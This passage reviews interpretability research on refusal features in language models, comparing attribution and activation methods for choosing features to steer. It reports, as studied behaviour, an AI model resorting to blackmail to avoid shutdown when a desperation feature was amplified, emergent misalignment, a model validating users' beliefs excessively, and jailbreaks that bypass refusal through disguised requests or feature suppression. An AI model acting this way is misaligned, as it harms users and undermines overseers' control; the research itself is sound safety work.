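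The same note applies the idea to a safety test for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which an assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. The first was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers amplified it. This shows that the feature can override the refusal, but not that lower desperation normally causes the model to refuse.

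In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make graphs less dependent on human judgement by automating the grouping and description of features. Their system uses each feature's measured effects as well as the texts that activate it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that elicits harmful advice, and steering those groups changed the behaviour.

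Two studies from autumn 2026 change what the graphs cover. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traces refusal in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through whole attention and MLP outputs instead of features. It builds the circuit with one set of questions and tests it on another, which guards against overfitting. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), on how models respond to suicidal thoughts, makes graphs for many words in each response and merges them, then ranks features by their average position across all the graphs. This method suits supportive replies that withhold dangerous details without a stock apology.

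## Intervention experiments on refusal features in open models

Only Anthropic can inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals. Most other experiments on refusal features use small open models, mainly the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Free feature dictionaries exist for both, so other researchers can repeat the work.

### What activates the refusal direction

In 2025, Lee, Breck and Arditi, whose work Yeo and colleagues build on, looked for the features in Gemma 2 2B that activate the refusal direction. As their target metric they took the strength of that direction at the last token before the reply. If *r* is the refusal direction and *x*_late is the residual stream at that point, the metric and the ranking are

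$$R = r \cdot x_{\text{late}}, \qquad g_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R$$

where *x* is the residual stream at an earlier layer and *dᵢ* is the decoder direction of feature *i*. They added up *gᵢ* over the tokens of the prompt.

This is the slope without the activation, which suited the three prompts because Gemma answered all of them and there was no refusal to explain. The metric doesn't depend on which word opens the reply, but it measures refusal only as well as the refusal direction represents it.

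The prompts asked for a strategy for hugging a person, a lab experiment to test the effect of a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay for a service by transfer. For the hugging prompt, the highest-ranked features included sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Features for greetings, farewells and social gestures, which fit an innocent reading of the request, ranked at the bottom. The highest-ranked features for the lab prompt included death and infectious disease, and those for the payment prompt included scams and fakes.

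The researchers then added one feature at a time to the prompt tokens but not the reply tokens, to change how the model processed the request without directly changing what it wrote. Gemma refused, and the reason in its reply matched the added feature. With the infectious-disease feature, the refusal was about the danger of creating a pathogen. Adding the refusal direction produced refusals with different content, and random features had less effect on the metric.

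The match between the feature and the model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence by itself. A model steered into refusing often produces a made-up justification, as when Arditi and colleagues got a warning about yoga, and a strong infectious-disease feature would probably bring disease into any reply. But the match and the refusal together are what we would expect if the feature changes what the model interprets the request to be about, and that interpretation then triggers a refusal.

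Lee, Breck and Arditi say that they wrote the three prompts by hand and that the selection was very cherry-picked. In their experience, the method works for prompts close to the border between refusing and answering, though even there it is sensitive to phrasing. For other prompts, it doesn't find features that make sense. This is probably the plateau problem again, since a small change in one feature may make no difference when a prompt is clearly harmless or clearly harmful. The method therefore looks most promising for borderline prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process.

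### When the first token picks the wrong features

Yeo and colleagues studied real refusals in both models. They first used ordinary attribution with integrated gradients, comparing the probability of "I" with that of the token that would start a compliant reply. On Gemma, many of the top features were for concepts unrelated to harm or refusal, such as creativity or programming syntax.

This happens because the metric gives a large score to any feature that separates the two opening tokens. If the compliant reply would begin with a block of code, for example, a programming feature gets a large score, even though it would have the same effect on a harmless coding question.

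The remedy is to keep only the few features in each layer whose decoder directions are most similar to the refusal direction, then rank those by attribution. The similarity filter removes features that only affect the wording, and the ranking removes features that resemble the refusal direction but have little effect on the prompt being studied.

Neither step worked reliably alone. Attribution alone did poorly, especially on Gemma. Ranking features only by similarity to the refusal direction did well on Llama but failed on Gemma. Yeo and colleagues think this is because the most similar features come disproportionately from the layer that supplied the direction, so a single ranking over all layers misses features in earlier layers. A third simple rule, which picks the features whose activation differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, had other problems, discussed below with the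 checks on unrelated abilities.

The two-step method ties the result closely to the refusal direction. Before attribution begins, it excludes any feature that causes refusals by a route unlike that direction. The direction also affects the attribution scores, because the baseline is the model's activity on the same prompt with the refusal direction removed. (Using a second, harmless prompt as the baseline would require one with the same number of tokens.) Yeo and colleagues concede that restricting the candidates this way may not be optimal. Other researchers have found several directions that control refusal, so the features Yeo and colleagues found are best read as the ones that work through this particular direction.

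### From harm to refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi linked concepts such as infectious disease directly to the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues asked whether there is an intermediate step, in which harm features activate separate refusal features.

They took seven categories of harmful request that the models refused more than 80% of the time, and found the top features for each. They classed the features on all seven lists as refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the rest as harm features, without relying on descriptions of the features. Intervening on the refusal features affected refusals much more than intervening on a category's harm features did, even within that category. The split resembles the shared core and specialised tail that Joad and colleagues found. It also fits the finding in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness directions can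 differ between categories of risk while refusal directions are more consistent.

But a feature that appears on only some of the lists may have nothing to do with harm. It could be there by chance. So the researchers suppressed the harm features and measured what happened to the refusal features at the end of the prompt, on the chat-format tokens where refusal features are most active. If *A* is their activation before the intervention and *A′* their activation after it, the suppression rate is

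$$\frac{A - A'}{A}$$

As a control, they did the same with random sets of features 100 times as large.

| Model | Features suppressed | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In both models, about half of the refusal features' activity depended on the harm features. The other half might come from harm features that the method missed, or from features for the chat format, which contributed to refusals in Haiku. The 0.19 for random features on Llama is high enough to suggest that part of the effect there comes from disturbing the model in general, although intervening on the random features hardly changed the probability of "I".

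The positions of the features support the view that harm features affect refusal features. In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a feature for risky behaviour that is active on the word "overdosing" can affect refusal features at the end of the prompt, but not the reverse. This argument is weaker for Gemma, where some harm features are also strongly active on the final tokens.

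Jailbreaks give some further evidence that harm and refusal features are separate. Yeo and colleagues compared plainly worded harmful requests, which the models refused, with disguised versions, which they answered. On Llama, the disguise weakened the refusal features by 40% but the harm features by only 10%, so the model apparently still represented the request as harmful. On Gemma, the figures were 73% and 49%, a much less clear separation. The researchers suggest that Gemma's harm features respond to particular words, which the disguise had replaced.

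### Controls, new prompts and graders

Damaging a model can easily stop it from refusing, so a drop in refusals needs several checks before it counts as evidence about refusal features.

The most basic check is to intervene on randomly chosen features as a control. Most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, and scaling an inactive feature changes nothing, so a random set drawn from the whole dictionary is a milder disturbance than its size suggests. On the same two models, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, drew as many random features as they had selected for each prompt, and only from those active on that prompt. Removing these random features almost never changed a refusal into an answer.

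As a second check, Yeo and colleagues ran the intervention in the other direction. They raised their features' activations on 100 harmless instructions, and both models refused more often. Damage to the models would not easily explain this, since a damaged model is more likely to produce gibberish than a refusal. The features chosen by similarity alone again did poorly on Gemma.

The study provides weaker evidence about new prompts. Yeo and colleagues tuned their settings on separate data, but they chose the features on the same prompts that they used to evaluate them. They say that they wanted to understand refusals rather than show that the features generalise. Their approach is reasonable for explaining why a model refused one particular prompt, because the cause has to be something that was active on that prompt. It isn't enough to support a claim about refusals in general, because someone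 who searches through thousands of features will find some that happen to work on the prompts at hand. It is partly reassuring that the shared refusal features overlapped by more than 60% with the features that the method selected on a different dataset.

The intervention could also harm unrelated abilities, so the table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K (school maths problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

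| How the features were chosen | GSM8K, Gemma | GSM8K, Llama | ARC, Gemma | ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | −39.0 | −0.9 | −10.6 | −2.8 |
| Similarity to refusal direction | −4.6 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −3.9 |
| Attribution | −2.2 | +1.8 | +0.1 | −2.5 |
| Similarity, then attribution | −2.1 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −4.1 |
| None (refusal direction itself) | −2.4 | +0.7 | −4.3 | −0.6 |

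Intervening on the features chosen by activation difference lowered Gemma's score on the maths problems from 62.2% to 23.2%. After that much damage, a change in refusals is weak evidence about what causes them. The two-step method lowered the score by only 2.1 points, but attribution alone lowered it by only 2.2, and its features had little to do with refusal. An intervention that does almost nothing will also leave a model's maths ability intact, so this check is only informative for features that have already passed the other checks. The two-step method also caused the largest loss on ARC with Llama, which suggests that some of the features it chose for Llama do more than control refusals.

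Finally, these experiments need a way to grade whether a reply is a refusal. The simplest graders search for phrases such as "I cannot" and count everything else as compliance, including a reply that just repeats the word "the". Yeo and colleagues found replies like this, as well as one that ignored the illegal part of a request and gave generic advice on starting a small business. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, often flagged the nonsensical replies as unsafe. Yeo and colleagues used a stricter classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, which checks that a reply does what the harmful request asked for. With a lax grader, the features that damage a model most could easily look like the best refusal features.

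### Reading the refusal features in a classifier

Refusal features can also be useful without intervention. Yeo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of these features, using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. They tested it on new plain requests and on disguised harmful ones that the model had answered. On Gemma it scored 0.86, compared with 0.68 for a classifier that used the whole residual stream. On Llama the scores were 0.75 and 0.51.

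As Yeo and colleagues describe the scoring, the correct answer for a disguised request that got past the model is "harmless", because the classifier is meant to detect the refusal signal, which is weak in those cases. On Llama, the residual-stream classifier scored only 0.03 on the disguised requests because it called nearly all of them harmful, which they were. The result is good evidence that the refusal features track whether the model will refuse. As a filter for dangerous requests, however, the refusal-feature classifier would let through the same disguised requests that the model fails to refuse. A better defence might use both classifiers and flag any request that the residual-stream classifier calls harmful but in which the refusal-feature classifier finds no refusal signal.

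It is also unclear how far such classifiers generalise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested SAE features from Gemma 2 on the related problem of whether a model distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Classifiers on the residual stream did better than SAE features within one kind of data, and the features transferred inconsistently to other kinds.

### Features that switch on when others are removed

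Prakash and colleagues searched for features that matter to refusals, and some of the ones they found were inactive on the prompts in question. Yet leaving these inactive features out of the intervention often changed the result. The likely explanation is the Hydra effect, in which they act as backups for the features that the intervention removed.

This is a problem for any method that scores features one at a time. Suppose that a harm feature has an activation of *a* = 4, and that a backup in a later layer has an activation of *b* = max(0, 3 − *a*), which is zero here. Let the target metric be *a* + *b*, so it equals 4. (The numbers are invented.)

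| | Harm feature | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from removing it alone | 1 | 0 |

Removing the harm feature lowers the metric by only 1, because the backup rises to 3. Removing both lowers it by 4. The plain score overestimates the effect of removing the harm feature, while integrated gradients gives the correct value. But every method gives the backup a score of zero, even though it would supply three quarters of the original metric if the harm feature were missing. A developer who traced an unjustified refusal to the harm feature and corrected only that might still see the model refuse.

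Prakash and colleagues also found that features interact. A statistical model that included pairs of features was better at identifying which features matter than one that weighted each feature separately. In Llama, the refusal features depended strongly on one another, while Gemma seemed to have more independent routes to refusal.

The evidence for backup features is less convincing on Llama than on Gemma. On Llama, most of the silent features that switched on did so at the special token that opens every text. No later token can affect that one, so the model's activity there is the same whatever the user asks. Features that switch on there are responding to the intervention and aren't a second detector of harm, though they may still affect the reply. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token because its activations are abnormally large and it comes before any harmful content. On Gemma, the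 backups switched on at a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues raised the backups' activations on a question about the benefits of meditation, Gemma warned that meditation was potentially harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to answer. The same test on Llama produced only a few stray uses of "no".

The features on any such list also depend on the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. For one part of Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries shared just 30% of their features. A second dictionary for the same model might therefore divide refusal into different features, and two features that look redundant in one dictionary could be a single feature in the other.

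### Dictionaries from base models

Yeo and colleagues used dictionaries that other researchers had trained on the base models, before any fine-tuning for chat. Using base-model dictionaries is common practice, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did so with GPT-4o. It saves a lot of compute, but refusal is one of the behaviours that fine-tuning changes most, so a base-model dictionary may well fail there.

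Yeo and colleagues trained some of the Gemma dictionaries further on chat data and compared how well the base and chat versions reconstructed the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the reconstructed and original directions was 0.98 for the chat version and 0.86 for the base version, which correspond to errors of about 11 and 31 degrees. The two versions differed little on ordinary text, but on the model's own replies the base dictionaries added roughly four to seven times as much prediction error as the chat versions. The researchers don't consider this important for their results because they selected their features on prompts, not replies. That seems fair, though the difference would matter to anyone who wanted to explain a refusal in the middle of a reply.

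The text used to train a dictionary may matter more than the model. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The web-text dictionary couldn't rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable features, and its best refusal feature was worse for steering than the refusal direction. The chat-data dictionary did better on both counts. One would expect this if refusals are rare in web text.

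One possible reason base dictionaries work on chat models is that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. For example, a base-model feature for caution could start responding to harmful requests. But some features may be new, and a base dictionary could miss them altogether. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses a dictionary shared between a base model and its chat version to look for features that exist only in the chat version. The paper also describes how the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model, and it includes a test to tell the two cases apart.

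### Harm and refusal in other languages

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a model should sometimes recognise harm without refusing. Languages with little training data offer a way to test this, because models refuse much less often in them. This could be because the model doesn't recognise the harm in those languages, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Swahili and Khmer. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages, and it still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others. In most languages, a random harmful prompt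 scored higher along this direction than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in English, often below the range where the model refuses. Adding more of the direction restored many, but not all, of the refusals.

Aziz and colleagues used another language model as a grader to identify refusals, and had people check 600 of its decisions. The checkers agreed with 92.5% of them. The grader's mistakes were more often responses wrongly labeled as refusals than refusals it missed.

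The result shows that much of the information about harm is present when the model fails to refuse, but not that harm and refusal have different directions. Aziz and colleagues took their harmfulness direction from the final token of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did for the refusal direction, whereas *HARC* takes the two directions from different tokens. Aziz and colleagues may therefore have measured a single signal that was too weak to cause a refusal.

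*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) is a better test because it constructs the harm and refusal directions independently. It examines Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages. The harm direction is computed by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, and the refusal direction by comparing replies in which the model refused with replies in which it complied. In the middle of the network, the harm directions for different languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the Indian languages. The harm and refusal directions were almost perpendicular at every layer.

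Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, so Kompella and Mahajan also took harmful requests that the model had answered and added the harm direction at every step of the reply. The model then refused 65% of them, and only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. Adding the harm direction in a single pass had no lasting effect, because the change faded before it reached the output. In Sarvam-30B, at least, recognising harm seems to lead to refusal over the course of the reply, perhaps partly because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

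They also used gradient times activation to find what produces the refusal. Near the end of the network, one block pushed strongly towards refusing (+9.5), while the attention in the same layer pushed against it (−8.9). Weakening that attention made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of general fluency. Editing only the attention heads selected by their scores had no effect, although many of the replies in that test ended before the model had committed to an answer. The scores apparently identified the right layer, but the test did not show that they identified the right heads.

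The main counterevidence comes from languages with even less data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova also measured how cleanly the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two clusters, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the clusters overlap. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. Adding the English refusal direction nearly eliminated harmful replies in Belarusian, but the model still complied with over 40% of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik.

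Models may also fail to understand the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The models didn't refuse more often in those languages, but their replies were less often harmful because more of them were unusable. A grader that checks only for harm would have counted this as better safety.

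Ivanova's results don't necessarily contradict those of Aziz and colleagues. Two groups of prompts can overlap heavily in most respects and still differ reliably along one direction, so a low clustering score is compatible with good separation along the harm direction. The two studies also used different languages and models. On balance, the 2026 work supports treating harm recognition and refusal as separate steps, though the most direct evidence comes from a single model. It also suggests that a model may fail to recognize harm in languages it has barely learned.

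## Attribution compared with activation as a way to choose features

A dictionary can contain millions of features, and testing one by steering means generating and grading many replies. Researchers therefore test only a shortlist, and they miss any causal feature that isn't on it. The simplest shortlists contain the features that are most active during the behaviour, or those whose activation differs most between two sets of texts. Attribution multiplies the activation by the slope, so it should leave out features that are active without affecting the output.

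### Choosing refusal features by activation

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues took their candidate features from a single example, in which the model refused a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. They kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently when amplified. The table shows the results, in percent, of amplifying it at two strengths in Phi-3 Mini. WildGuard is a safety benchmark, and the last three rows give accuracy on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions.

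| | No steering | Milder | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |

The steered model did worse on ordinary tasks because it answered more questions incorrectly. The researchers found no case in which it refused a benchmark question. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, it picked answer C far more often than any other.

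The same search also found a feature for Western philosophy. Amplifying it made Phi-3 Mini bring up philosophy in unrelated answers, and could lower accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature did. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the losses probably reflect a general weakness of feature steering rather than a conflict between safety and ability. The philosophy feature also shows the weakness of choosing features by activation, because it was active during a refusal with no obvious connection to philosophy. Only the later steering test could distinguish it from the features that affected refusal. Testing each candidate this way works for a list of under 100, but would take far too long for thousands.

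Researchers still choose refusal features by activation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, wrote an example of a harmful request followed by a refusal, ran it through Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models, and looked for features that were often and strongly active on the refusal's tokens. Steering with the chosen feature raised the 4-billion-parameter model's refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 69% to 95%, but also raised its refusals of safe ones from 3% to 52%. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues compared how often each feature was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered. This removes features that are active on every prompt. But harmful prompts also differ from harmless ones in topic and wording, so some of the remaining features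 may have nothing to do with refusing.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined four such rules on other tasks, such as making text less toxic. They kept the top half of a 100-feature list and replaced the rest with random picks from slightly further up and down the ranking. Some of the 32 lists they made this way steered better than the original, but a few could do so by luck even if the ranking were good. More convincingly, they found that adding more top-ranked features did not keep improving the steering, and sometimes made it worse. One reason they suggest is that dictionaries often split a concept into several similar features, some of which rank low even though they steer about as well as the others.

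### OpenAI's paired completions

OpenAI's researchers had previously used activation differences to choose features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The paper studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. The researchers compared a model before and after the fine-tuning, picked the features whose activation had changed most, and steered with each. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which made the original model answer like a comically evil character.

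In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing pointed out that the features that change most may not cause the bad behaviour, and that the comparison requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. They instead used attribution to build the shortlist from a single model.

Their first case was a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had become misaligned on other subjects too. They used prompts that it sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and sampled 35 pairs of replies, each with a misaligned completion *C* and an aligned completion *C′* of the same prompt. The difference in attribution for feature *i* at prompt token *t* is

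$$\Delta_{i,t} = \big((x_t - \bar x)\cdot d_i\big)\;\Big(d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_t}\big[\log p(C) - \log p(C')\big]\Big)$$

where *xₜ* is the model's activity at that token, *x̄* is its average over many prompts, and *dᵢ* is the feature's decoder direction. They averaged this over the tokens of the prompt and over all the pairs.

Both completions follow the same prompt, so the model's activity at the prompt tokens is identical for both, and only the gradients differ. A feature gets a high score if it was unusually active while the model read the prompt and pushed the model toward the bad completion over the good one. The method misses features that become active only once the model has started to reply. This may matter little for refusals, because refusal features were most active at the end of the prompt in the models that Yeo and colleagues studied.

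Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. Many of them promoted words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". They then suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, amplified it in a separate model that was not misaligned, and had GPT-5 grade the new replies. They did the same with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. They also steered with random features to see how large an effect to expect by chance.

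More of the features chosen by attribution than by activation could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and the average change was larger. The same was true in the second case, which used 148 pairs of replies and concerned a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

This is good evidence that the new procedure finds more features that can change the behaviour. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from attribution itself, because the attribution procedure also compares two replies by the same model, whereas the activation procedure compares two models. Fine-tuning can change many activations that have little to do with the bad answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features whose activation rose or fell most in four models after such training. Judging by their descriptions, most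 were unrelated to alignment, and many concerned the structure of the prompt or the conversation.

A useful control would be to compare activations within the same pairs of replies, using the reply tokens, since activations on the prompt are the same. If activation differences did nearly as well as attribution, the pairing would explain most of attribution's advantage. Comparing activations between models remains common. For example, *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method for preventing emergent misalignment, uses changes in activation to narrow down more than 60,000 features before testing any of them causally.

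In OpenAI's study, the model itself wrote both replies in each pair, because features that raise the probability of someone else's text did not cause that text to be written. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a related problem. A model may assign a higher probability to a truthful answer than to a false one and still write neither, because both are improbable. Attribution on such a pair would explain a difference in probability that never affects what the model writes.

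The need for two completions limits which refusals the method can explain. A model that only sometimes refuses to explain how to kill a Python process will supply both. If it always refuses, the researcher has to write the answer, and the scores become harder to interpret. The study examined misaligned answers, so it doesn't show directly that paired attribution would find better refusal features.

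### The "provocative" feature

The researchers were surprised that the same feature had the highest attribution difference in both cases. It was also the strongest feature they tested from either list. Amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second.

The feature promotes words such as "outrage", "unacceptable" and "evil". It is most active on heated political argument in ordinary web text. When the researchers amplified it, the model's replies became aggressive and often violent in tone. They named it the "provocative" feature.

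One possible explanation is that a tendency toward extremes contributes to both wrong health advice and excessive agreement, though the two seem to have little in common. Another is that this feature can change almost any reply enough for a grader to object. The steering results fit both explanations. The attribution ranking is some evidence for the first, because the feature had to be unusually active on the original prompts to score highly, and it ranked first on two separate sets of replies.

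### Comparing the two rankings on the same text

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it ranks features both ways on the same model and text. Its method, GradSAE, averages the gradient-times-activation score over the tokens of the prompt, and its baseline averages the activation alone.

They took questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, removed the top features under each ranking, and measured the percentage of answers that were still exactly right.

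| Features removed | Most active | Highest GradSAE score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 85.5 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 75.4 | 37.8 |
| Half as many as are active on the last token | 53.4 | 30.6 |

Removing the ten features with the highest GradSAE scores spoiled almost half the answers, while removing the ten most active features spoiled only 8%. Features at the bottom of either ranking had almost no effect. The researchers also replaced the top ten features with the top ten from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer that question instead. It did 8.0% of the time with GradSAE's features and 4.6% with the most active ones. Both rates are low, so neither ranking captured most of what makes the model answer one question rather than another.

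The removal test somewhat favours GradSAE, because its score estimates the effect of removal. But the test shows that activation alone is a poor substitute for that estimate. The main experiments covered only question answering, where the output depends closely on details of the passage, so the gap may be larger or smaller for refusals.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, give a reason to check such comparisons carefully. They studied how GPT-2 Small represents the sentiment of film reviews. At first, attributions computed for each sentence seemed much better at identifying the important features than attributions averaged over many sentences. This advantage disappeared when they considered only features that were active in the sentence. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so a method can look good just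 because it selects active features. This can't explain GradSAE's result, because choosing the most active features also avoids inactive ones.

They also found that several attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects. Rank correlations were 0.42 to 0.80 between methods, but below 0.3 between the methods and the size of the effects. Part of the mismatch is probably because the attributions explained a separate classifier trained on the features, whereas the effects of the interventions were measured in GPT-2's own logits. Still, if two attribution methods produce similar lists of refusal features, that doesn't confirm that either list is correct.

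Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, help explain why the most active features can have little effect on a model's output. They distinguish input features, whose activation closely tracks particular words in the text, from output features, which raise the probability of particular words when amplified. Few of the thousands of features they examined in two Gemma 2 models were strongly both. One feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect until the model began repeating "school". Another did not closely track particular words in the text, but amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

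Discarding features with little effect on the output improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark for such methods. At one place in the model the score rose from 0.29 to 0.55, and at another from 0.39 to 0.47. (The paper's headline figure, a two- to threefold improvement, compares the filtered features with scores that the benchmark's creators had published.)

But this filter could be a bad choice for refusals. It selects features that directly promote certain words, and features in the middle layers of the models tended to score low on both measures. A feature for harmful requests might cause a refusal by activating later features, without directly promoting any particular word. Attribution would be more likely to find it because the gradient includes those indirect effects.

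An important feature can also be missing from the dictionary, in which case no ranking will find it. Dictionaries are ordinarily trained to reconstruct the model's activations, which biases them against features with small activations and large effects. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Features that Make a Difference*, correct for this by using gradients during training, and call the resulting dictionaries g-SAEs. They found some evidence that the features in these dictionaries are better for steering on average.

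### What this means for refusal features

There is less direct evidence on refusals. *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a small model, features chosen by their circuit influence affected refusal more than features chosen by their activation. But in Yeo and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, plain attribution with a one-token target picked many irrelevant features, so attribution does not make up for a poor target.

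Activation differences are also useful when a model rarely refuses, because attribution is hard to use with so few refusals to analyse. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against harmful requests that look like ordinary tasks. The defence uses attribution on the opening of the model's own harmful reply to choose features to suppress, and activation differences to choose refusal features to amplify. The base model refused only 3.7% of these requests, but activation differences can be computed from refusals that the researchers supply.

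The defence reduced harmful replies from 90% to 26% and raised refusals to 64%. An adapted version of O'Brien and colleagues' method reduced harmful replies to 65%, but the model refused 2% of the requests and produced degenerate text for 19%. These results support combining suppression with amplification. They don't show which rule chooses better features, because Ding and colleagues never used both rules for the same purpose.

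### Does steering reward the right features?

Most of these studies judge a feature by how much amplifying it changes the output. This is a sensible test if the goal is to control a model, but amplifying a feature can change the output a lot even if the feature contributed little to the original behaviour.

In an invented example, a feature for killing has an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5, so it contributed 2 to a refusal. A feature for outrage has an activation of 0.1 and a slope of 2, so it contributed 0.2. If a researcher steers by adding 5 to each activation and the slopes stay constant, the killing feature raises the target metric by 2.5 and the outrage feature raises it by 10. The outrage feature has four times the effect in the steering test, although it contributed a tenth as much to the refusal.

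In this simple case, steering measures only the slope. Unlike activation difference, attribution includes the slope, so it has a built-in advantage in a steering test. That advantage may explain some of attribution's success in OpenAI's study. By the same reasoning, ranking by slope alone should do even better on that test.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compared ranking features by slope alone with ranking them by slope weighted by activation, in a vision model. Steering with the features chosen by slope alone had slightly larger effects at low strengths, but these effects levelled off sooner as the strength increased. Weighting by activation was generally more selective, especially when the researchers steered with many features at once. Slope alone had picked features that were largely absent from the image. Activation may therefore matter for steering as well, though it's uncertain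 whether this holds for language models.

Features with very large effects can also be trivial. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) describes a dictionary of 16,384 features in which the one with the largest effect on next-token predictions simply raised the logit of the letter "k". Its effect was twelve times that of the runner-up. In a search for refusal features, one that only raises the logit of "I" could similarly rank first. But only about 20 features in that dictionary were this trivial, so discarding every feature that acts directly on the output would also remove meaningful ones.

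Wang and Veitch make the strongest case that a successful intervention isn't evidence of where a behaviour comes from. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. A common method had identified 16 of its 1,024 attention heads as important for truthfulness, and simple steering worked much better at those heads than at random ones. The researchers then used training to find the best possible edit at each location. These edits worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, whether they were made at the 16 chosen heads or at 16 random ones. Of 24 single heads they tried, 5 were each enough on their own, and none of these stood out under the original method. An older paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), similarly warns that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary for the behaviour or the best one to edit.

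The objection applies less strongly to OpenAI's study. Steering with one feature can only move the model along a fixed direction, whereas trained edits can introduce almost any new behaviour. The study also used random features as a baseline. But steering may still fail to separate good candidates from mediocre ones. Joad and colleagues built 11 lists of features from different kinds of refusal and steered Gemma 2 9B with each. Depending on the list, the model refused 71% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 65% to 100% of the harmless ones. The researchers say they used such interventions to test whether their directions were relevant, not to establish that the directions cause refusals.

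Suppressing a feature in a model that already misbehaves, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing also did, comes closer to testing what the model used. Even this can overshoot if it pushes the feature below any value it would normally take. Setting the feature to zero or to its average on the original prompts would avoid that, and would remove the advantage of features that strongly affect the output when changed but were barely active. For refusals, a fair comparison could take harmless prompts that a model sometimes refuses, rank the features by each rule, and count how many refusals disappear when the top features in each ranking are suppressed.

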